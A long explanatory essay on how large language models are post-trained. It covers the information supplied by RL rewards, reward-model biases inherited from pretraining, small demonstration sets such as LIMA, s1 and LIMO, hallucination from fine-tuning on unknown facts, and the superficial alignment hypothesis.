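
The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning on long tasks supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining. He starts with a single token, which takes about 16 bits to pick from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. That falls to about 11 bits once a model has learned how common each token is, and it is about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

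A pass/fail reward, by contrast, supplies at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and that its May 2025 version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million output tokens. He also assumes that generating a token and training on it takes about as much compute as pretraining on one. This understates the compute reinforcement learning needs, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than processing existing text.

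On these figures, pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token on reasoning problems and less than 0.000001 on long software tasks.

To check that models absorb 3 bits per token, Ord compares GPT-4's size with its training data. He estimates that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which take 3 × 10¹³ bits to write down, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, so it has room for 3 bits per token. But that figure counts all the bits needed to write the parameters down. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times the ceiling for reasoning problems.

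The gap widens when the model usually fails. At a pass rate of 1% and 10,000 tokens per rollout, the reward supplies only 0.000008 bits per token. This information is also spread unevenly, because with eight attempts per problem, 92% of groups contain no success and produce no update.

Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs five such rises to pass every time. Four of them happen below 10%, where rewards supply little information, so something else, such as pretraining, mid-training or demonstrations, has to bring the model most of the way.

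*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that the starting model matters this much. Its rewards came from a reward model instead of an automatic check. Among models with 70 to 500 million parameters, reinforcement learning raised the reward by more than 0.2 only if the model's perplexity after SFT was below about 20 (a loss of 4.3 bits per token). Models with higher perplexity gained almost nothing or got worse. The threshold applies to the datasets and model sizes in the study, and larger models may have a different one.

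Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. He expects the shortage of information to limit models' breadth, so that they improve greatly on the tasks developers train them on but gain few unexpected abilities elsewhere. Similarly, DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman strength at one game, but training on it usually made another harder to learn.

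The ceilings don't predict how fast a model improves. Ord claims separately that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more compute at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests this may be overstated.

### Few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning often works within a few hundred steps. In the version of Gernitis's experiment with one reward per answer, accuracy on MATH rose from about 38% to 52% after 1,600 rollouts. The model made four attempts at each problem, so the rewards supplied at most 930 bits. A few paragraphs of web text contain as much information, at 3 bits per token, but training on them would be very unlikely to raise accuracy by 14 points.

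A possible explanation is that the reward bits all concern the outcome the developer wants, such as correct answers to maths problems, while most pretraining bits concern something else. In the earlier example, each sentence about someone's favourite colour supplies 1.5 bits, which don't help with a maths problem. This is a hypothesis, because nobody knows what share of pretraining bits is relevant to a given task.

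Pretraining takes in 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens, while a reasoning rollout of the same length yields at most one bit. The hypothesis therefore implies that reinforcement learning supplies more relevant information per token than pretraining only if fewer than 1 in 30,000 pretraining bits concern the task.

For ordinary conversation, that seems unlikely. If 2.7% of web text is conversational, and 1% of the information in that text concerns how to respond, the relevant share is 1 in 3,700. Pretraining would still supply eight times as much relevant information per token. A share below 1 in 30,000 is plausible for behaviour that people rarely write down, such as noticing that a proof attempt is failing and starting again. Relevance may therefore explain the success of RLVR on long reasoning problems better than it explains how a model learns to hold a conversation.

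The comparison between SFT and RLVR in the TinyLoRA experiments fits the hypothesis. When the trained parameters can hold only a few hundred bits, SFT has to use them to reduce the model's loss on every word of the demonstration, including words that don't affect the answer. Morris and colleagues give the same explanation. But the model hadn't written the solutions in their SFT data, and the mismatch with its own style could also explain SFT's low scores.

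SFT on the model's own successful answers would remove that mismatch. If it did worse than reinforcement learning, that wouldn't settle whether the hypothesis is right, although supporters might expect such a result because the loss still covers every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they hold no new information about the task beyond the fact that the answers passed. SFT on successes also ignores failures, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less likely.

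A reward bit is also noisy. A model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, and the update then makes every token of that argument more probable. A single success doesn't show whether a step helped solve the problem or was an irrelevant habit, such as starting with "Okay". Over many rollouts, features unrelated to success should appear about equally often in passes and failures, so their effects tend to cancel.

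The number of bits is also a poor predictor of how much a user will notice. In the South African example at β = 0.1, a KL divergence of only 6.6 bits separated a model that was nearly always wrong from one that was nearly always right. Researchers can also measure this distance as the length of the shortest program that turns the starting model into one that does the task. By either measure, a small amount of feedback can have a large effect when the base model is close to the desired behaviour, but it cannot teach a model a language from scratch.

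### What a reward model can stretch

In RLHF, each human judgement supplies at most 1 bit, but a reward model trained on those judgements can score any number of answers without another human label, as InstructGPT's did. Each score has many digits, so it can also distinguish a slightly better answer from a much better one.

The reward model's score depends only on the prompt, the answer and the model's parameters. Those parameters come from the comparisons it was trained on and the language model that the developer started with. Scoring another million answers transfers more of what the reward model has learned to the policy, but it adds no information about what people prefer. The developer needs new comparisons for that.

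The answer key similarly limits how much information RLVR can supply. If every answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, the key to 10,000 problems would hold at most 100,000 bits, no matter how often the model attempted them. A developer can raise that limit by adding problems.

The reward model can apply a few judgements widely. From comparisons about several countries, it might learn that raters prefer answers that name the current president. To apply this preference to Namibia, it needs the name of Namibia's president, which it may have learned from pretraining rather than from the comparisons.

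Pretraining also influences a reward model's preferences where the labels don't settle them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

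Across all ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The team found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any fine-tuning. When the team then trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and persisted. One of their datasets had about 77,000 comparisons, so it could supply at most 77,000 bits about everything raters cared about, and probably very few of those concerned love or freedom.

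The differences were medium-sized, and the tests used single words. In a longer answer, accuracy and clarity may affect the score more than the values its words suggest. Still, two developers who buy the same comparisons can reward different answers because they started from different base models.

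## How good, and how many, must the demonstrations be?

InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Raters often liked the model's answers as much as those of commercial assistants. Later studies have found other tasks where about a thousand examples produce large gains, and some where scores keep rising after hundreds of thousands.

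### LIMA

The 1,000 examples contained about 750,000 tokens. Of the examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. Another 50 came from a collection of language tasks, and the team wrote the remaining 200.

On Stack Exchange, the team picked highly rated questions and took the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. As a result, the answers all resembled those of a helpful assistant, even though the prompts varied a lot.

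This design follows from Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If fine-tuning only has to teach a format, a small set of examples should be enough. LIMA's success is indirect evidence for the hypothesis. More direct tests compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

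Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers to the same 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 demonstrations.

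These percentages include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so its result doesn't isolate what RLHF contributed. Team members also wrote 230 of the test prompts. Different groups wrote the training and test prompts, but the paper acknowledges that the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

LIMA did worse on tasks that its 1,000 training examples covered thinly or not at all. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the model gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious test prompts. None of the examples was a multi-turn conversation, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 example conversations to the 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

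Zhou and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored 0.5 points higher than those trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered Stack Exchange models also scored higher than models trained on wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. The team takes this as evidence that varied prompts help, though the two sites differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the score.

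The filter selected for style as well as quality, so the 0.5 points may have little to do with accuracy. A grader that rates helpfulness may also miss improvements in difficult reasoning. The plateau is therefore mainly evidence about how helpful answers to ordinary questions seem.

### A thousand examples of reasoning

For competition mathematics, a harder case, developers have usually trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of solutions. In early 2025, two groups reported large gains from about a thousand. Both fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions that include checks and corrections.

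For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Training on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning.

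Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. They chose solutions that reached the right answer, explained the difficult steps and checked intermediate results. Training on these examples raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The other group reported 26.7% for the same starting model, 10 points higher, so scores depend heavily on how the test is set up.

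How the examples are selected also seems to matter. In the s1 experiments, training on 1,000 random examples gave a score of 36.7%, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as before training. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the 1,000 used for s1. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full set, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit from using all the examples.

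### Where more examples keep helping

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that scores rose steadily as the number of examples grew from 316 to 31,600. Their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples in maths, code and science, and raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 69.0%.

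In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts from the same dataset. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose with the logarithm of the prompt count. The company estimates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts if the trend holds, a gain of roughly 4 points for each doubling of the data.

The table lists these results with others that Muennighoff and colleagues and Guha and colleagues report. Bespoke-Stratos is an open set of 17,000 reasoning examples. The DeepSeek models learned from 800,000 examples through SFT alone.

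| Training set | Examples | Model parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 32 billion | 57.1% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 32 billion | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 32 billion | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 7 billion | 14.3% |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 7 billion | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 7 billion | 51.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 7 billion | 69.0% |

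The groups used different tests and had different models write the solutions, so small differences between their results mean little. But some patterns are too large to dismiss. Training on a thousand examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model most of the way to the DeepSeek result, though hundreds of thousands more added 15 points or more. Training on the same 17,000 examples brought a large model to 63.3% but a small one to only 14.3%.

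### What the small sets rely on

Pretraining probably matters most. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the 817 LIMO examples. It is an older model with the same size and architecture, but its pretraining data had less maths and code, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on 500 problems from MATH, compared with 94.8%. Some of that gap must have existed before fine-tuning, since Qwen1.5 was the weaker model, but the examples didn't close it.

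Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, calls the ability "latent in pretrained weights". Neither work tests this explanation directly. The Qwen comparison supports it, but a better base model would also help if the examples taught something new that builds on existing knowledge.

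The counts also leave out earlier post-training. LIMA started from a base model, but s1 and LIMO started from one that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so their thousand examples added to a much larger set.

Most of the solutions came from strong reasoning models, some of which had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, and says copying a strategy takes much less work than finding it. A thousand demonstrations may be enough to teach a model a strategy that took millions of attempts to find.

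A thousand examples can also be a lot of text. A thousand solutions averaging 5,000 tokens would contain 5 million tokens, about nine times as many as all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. The model learns partly from the length of the solutions. In the LIMO experiments, models trained on better solutions wrote longer answers with more words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Self-correction of this kind is scarce in web text, so a base model may seldom write it even if it knows the mathematics. Demonstrations can make the model correct itself more often and write longer answers, which give it more text in which to find its mistakes.

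### Wrong solutions, hard questions and weak teachers

The demonstrations don't all have to be right. An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues tested several ways to remove bad answers and found that none clearly helped. For maths, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0% across eight benchmarks, against 41.6% for a random selection of the same size.

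One possible reason is that a check removes more answers to hard questions than to easy ones. It may therefore improve accuracy but leave an easier set of questions, and difficult questions seem to be valuable. In a LIMO experiment, a model trained on 500 problems from past AIME contests scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16-point improvement from the choice of problems alone. Familiarity with the contest can't explain all of the improvement, because the model also did better on MATH than models trained on problems from MATH itself.

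Ye and colleagues found that solution quality had a large effect. They sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality levels, and a model trained on the best level beat one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024. They graded the solutions on organisation, explanation and self-checking, and the solutions in their dataset had already passed a check of the final answer. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that wrong answers do little harm. For reasoning, how a solution proceeds seems to matter more than whether its final answer is correct.

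The strongest model doesn't necessarily write the best demonstrations for training. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9, 8 and 23 points on three of the benchmarks. Yet when Guha and colleagues fine-tuned on each model's solutions to their maths questions, QwQ-32B's solutions led to an average score of 44.2% and DeepSeek-R1's to 41.6%. They don't establish why QwQ-32B's solutions worked better.

Their results on variety seem to conflict with LIMA's. Drawing coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, while spreading the same number over 16 sources gave 36.4%. But the extra sources were worse, so adding variety also lowered quality. The benchmarks covered only maths, code and science, whereas an assistant's users ask about almost anything. A model can have trouble with a kind of request that is missing from its demonstrations, as LIMA did with conversations.

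### When the SFT score misleads

These studies judge demonstrations by how well the model does straight after SFT, but developers often continue with reinforcement learning, and the best demonstrations to use before it may be different. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RLVR, which used automatic checks of answers to maths problems. In one comparison, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 5% lower on MATH after SFT on varied examples without repetition than after SFT on fewer examples repeated several times. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the varied examples scored 5.94% higher than the other.

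Short solutions were misleading in a similar way. Models learned from them quickly, probably because the solutions resembled what the models would have written anyway, but after reinforcement learning these models performed worse than models trained on a random selection.

For example, suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. Model A scores higher, 50% to 40%. But reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, and model A's attempts at any given problem are either all right or all wrong, so it has nothing to learn from. Model B produces a mix of right and wrong answers to nearly every problem and could improve on all of them.

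The models differ in pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which is 50% for model A and almost 100% for model B. When Kang and colleagues compared SFT datasets, the rank correlation between pass@64 after SFT and the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for a Mistral model. The correlation between ordinary accuracy after SFT and the final score was only about 0.7.

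If only the number of examples or epochs changes, the loss on held-out solutions also helps to predict the final result. When this loss rises sharply, the model tends to gain less from reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT and LIMA teams both trained past the point where held-out loss was lowest, because the answers kept improving. That is reasonable when SFT is the last stage, as it was for LIMA. When RLHF follows, the extra training may reduce how much the model gains from it, but Kang and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning with automatic rewards.

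Repeating examples can still help. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the data beat one pass over all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning. With more repetition, the Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two.

All the SFT datasets raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score considerably, but several lowered the score it reached after reinforcement learning. Only datasets that included the longest solutions clearly improved that final score. SFT can therefore raise a model's score a lot without improving its score after reinforcement learning.

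### Imitation without competence

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT also produced models that looked more improved than they were. In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. To examine these claims, Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

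On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models closed little of the gap to ChatGPT except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. More imitation data brought little broad improvement, while a larger base model helped much more. The small models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters who didn't check the facts took this for competence.

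Later results make the conclusion less general. OpenThoughts3 also consists of another model's output, but training on it produced large gains on problems with checkable answers. Its solutions concentrate on a few subjects and show the steps, which a student model can reuse on new problems. A short factual answer gives the student model nothing to reuse, because learning the name of one country's president doesn't help it name another's.

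### Facts the model doesn't know

Even correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a contractor looks up when a small town's hall opened and writes "1887", a date that never appeared in the model's pretraining text. Before fine-tuning, the model gives half its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other half evenly over 100 plausible years. The probability of "1887" is then 0.005, and the loss is 5.3.

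Training could lower the loss by making the model memorise the date, but that helps with only one question. It could also stop the model from admitting ignorance, which would raise the probability of each year to 1% and lower the loss to 4.6. This second change lowers the loss by the same 0.7 on every demonstration of this kind, so the updates from all of them push the model towards it. The model learns to name a plausible year whether or not it knows the right one.

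John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. He added that, conversely, if a contractor admits not knowing something that the model does know, the demonstration teaches the model to withhold what it knows. The contractor usually can't tell what the model knows.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They turned entries from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions and asked Google's PaLM 2 each one many times. If the model never answered correctly, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

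The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned the unknown ones. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered about 38% of test questions correctly at its peak, but only 26% once it had memorised the training set. When trained on facts it had sometimes got right beforehand, it scored about 43% and stayed there. Stopping training early avoided most of the drop in accuracy, because the model had by then learned few of the unknown facts.

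The invented example explains why a model guesses, but Gekhman and colleagues found that their model also began to make mistakes about facts it had known before. Perhaps it learned that the expected answer needn't agree with what it had stored. The study covered only one model and short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or other kinds of answers.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues studied what a fine-tuned model does when it doesn't know the answer. In multiple-choice training data, they varied how often each letter was the correct answer to questions unfamiliar to the model. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its choices came to the proportions of correct letters in those unfamiliar examples. When they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar examples with "I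 don't know", the model gave that reply to unfamiliar questions instead of guessing.

This suggests that developers can keep hard questions if they first test what the model knows and then write the demonstrations to match. Meta described such a procedure for Llama 3 in 2024. The model wrote questions about passages from its pretraining data, answered each question several times, and then checked the answers against the passage in a separate pass. The developers trained it to decline questions where its answers were consistently informative but wrong.

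If a model has to learn new facts, developers can train it on documents before the final post-training. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents in 2025, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but it became much worse at following instructions. It still got more than half the questions wrong, so a company assistant built this way would also need demonstrations of when to decline to answer.

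### Who writes demonstrations now

Other models wrote most of Olmo 3's demonstrations. Human experts can still demonstrate things that no available model does well, and can check facts against the world. But they work slowly, and a small group of them tends to write about what interests its members. LIMA names the effort of writing good examples as the main limitation of its method. Experts also know much that the model doesn't, so their demonstrations are more likely to cause the problem of unknown facts.

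A teacher model can write millions of demonstrations, including several different answers to the same question. Guha and colleagues used 16 answers per question, which worked about as well as using more questions with fewer answers each. But Thinking Machines estimated that writing the solutions for 400,000 prompts took more than twice as much computation as training on them.

The student also inherits the teacher's errors and habits. It learns only from the teacher's text, which may not prepare it to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose that, on average, the student makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens that the teacher would never make. A 10,000-token solution then has a 63% chance of containing at least one. After the first such mistake, the student is continuing a text unlike any it trained on, and further mistakes become more likely.

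Developers can avoid this mismatch by sampling answers from the model itself and keeping those that pass a check. These answers are in the model's own style and rarely depend on facts it doesn't know. They are only as accurate as the check, which can pass a right answer with a faulty argument. They also cover easy problems much better than hard ones. If the model attempts each problem 16 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 14 demonstrations on average, while one it solves 5% of the time yields fewer than one. Developers can reduce this imbalance by capping the number of demonstrations per problem, but a cap doesn't add any for problems the model never solved.

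Even fine-tuning a model on its own answers can make it worse if the answers aren't filtered. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, the model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. On average, such training should leave the model unchanged, but each batch differs slightly from that average. The updates therefore gradually move the model away from the version that generated the answers, and the answers no longer match what the current model would generate.

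## How much of the fine-tuned behaviour was already in the base model?

When asked who South Africa's president is, a base model might continue with another quiz question. After fine-tuning, it answers "Cyril Ramaphosa". The name probably appeared many times in its pretraining data, so fine-tuning may only have changed how the model responds to the question. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a fine-tuned model learned nearly everything it can do in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly changed how it uses what it had learned.

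*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups the evidence for the hypothesis under three claims: a few examples are enough to adapt a model, changing a few parameters is enough, and a good prompt is enough without changing any. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations support the first claim, and TinyLoRA's 13 parameters support the second. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a model might need changes to only 13 parameters but tens of thousands of attempts to find the right values, and a prompted model might get the tone of an answer right but the arithmetic wrong.

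### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions one token at a time. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two pairs of models that differed only by SFT gave similar results.

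The two models' predictions differed most near the start of an answer. The tokens the base model ranked low were often words that organise an answer or decline a request, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". The predictions differed less on facts. For example, when the right answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first, and it could write the rest of the answer fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

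This is good evidence that the facts came from pretraining. But at every position, the test gives the base model the beginning of a good answer, which it would otherwise have to write itself. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and any of them could change the rest of the answer.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how much such tokens matter by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with RLVR, one using the SimpleRL recipe and the other using DAPO. The base model solved about 8% of AIME 2024 problems, the SimpleRL version 25% and the DAPO version 45%. Yet the SimpleRL version gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions, and the DAPO version at more than 83%.

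The team then let the base model write the solutions, but took the next token from the RLVR model wherever the two models' probabilities clearly differed. With the SimpleRL version, changing about 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. With the DAPO version, changing about 280 tokens raised it to 44%. When the SimpleRL version instead wrote the solutions and the base model supplied about 29 tokens, accuracy fell back to 8%, even though most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable.

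A small share of changed tokens can therefore account for the whole improvement. The base model couldn't have identified those 38 tokens by itself, because the experiment needed the trained model at every position to determine when to intervene and which token to use. But the changes mostly favoured tokens to which the base model already gave high probability. Where the models clearly differed, the RLVR version's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

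SFT on the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions than RLVR did. The sparse changes in these RLVR runs may therefore not be typical of fine-tuning in general.

### A prompt in place of training

If a base model lacks only the right opening and style, a prompt should be able to supply them. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token text placed before every question. It contains general instructions for an assistant and three example answers, including one about renewable energy and one to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. The answers start by engaging with the question, often list details, and end with a short summary. The one about the friend also comforts the user and suggests something constructive.

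GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful prompts. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. Llama-2-7B, a weaker model, rose from 2.90 without examples to 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the chat version's 4.47. Plainly written examples raised it only to 3.18, so much of the gain came from the style of URIAL's examples. Lin and colleagues found that the models were still weak at maths and coding with URIAL, and they think such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

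Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up. For all nine models, the average score over both answers was lower with URIAL than with official fine-tuning. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Fine-tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Fine-tuned, follow-up |
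|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat official fine-tuning on first answers only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had originally tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-answer score rose by 0.1 with URIAL but by 1.6 with fine-tuning. Either the later fine-tuning added more, or URIAL's fixed prompt brought out less of what the newer model could do.

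The follow-up scores are low partly because URIAL's examples contain only one question and one answer each. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with two questions, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71. The fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

They also found that some of URIAL's success came from the settings used to choose tokens. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, whereas the fine-tuned version did about equally well with all of them, so fine-tuning had made good answers reliable. Comparing token ranks can hide this change, because the most probable token ranks first whether its probability is 30% or 99%.

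The examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Mistral scored 6.94 when the prompt contained only the answers, almost the same as with both questions and answers. When Zhao and colleagues paired the questions with answers to other kinds of task, the score fell to 4.13, well below the score with no examples. Adding more good examples helped only up to about 10 to 30. SFT on the same high-quality examples produced first answers about as good as those from prompting, but clearly better follow-up answers.

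### More examples and new facts

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough. They used SFT to train Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or factual questions that take several steps. Accuracy rose with the number of examples D roughly as

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

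where b depends on the model and the task. Under this formula, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so there is no point at which a small set has done all the work. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

GPT-4o classified the mistakes that Llama-3-8B made on GSM8K, whose training solutions broke each problem into smaller questions. After training on 100 examples, the model had learned most of what it would learn about the format, but its reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to 7,500.

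In another comparison, they trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it rated the LIMA-trained model's answer better 84.4% of the time and the other model's better 0.24% of the time. Its ratings evidently favoured the chatty style and didn't penalise wrong answers. LIMA and URIAL both relied on such ratings, which weakens their support for the hypothesis.

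The rising scores show that fine-tuning can do more with many examples than with a few, but not where the ability comes from. GSM8K needs only school arithmetic, which appears many times in pretraining data, so the extra examples may train the model to use that arithmetic more reliably. Pretraining also continued to matter, since models that started out better at a task stayed ahead as the fine-tuning data grew.

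Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can learn new knowledge after pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Some questions were direct, such as which artist had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023. Others took two steps, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version trained with SFT to answer two-step questions about older facts. The table shows accuracy on two-step questions about the new events.

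| How the model received the new facts | Base model | Fine-tuned on older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 27% |
| Further SFT on the direct questions | 37% | 55% |
| The relevant fact in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

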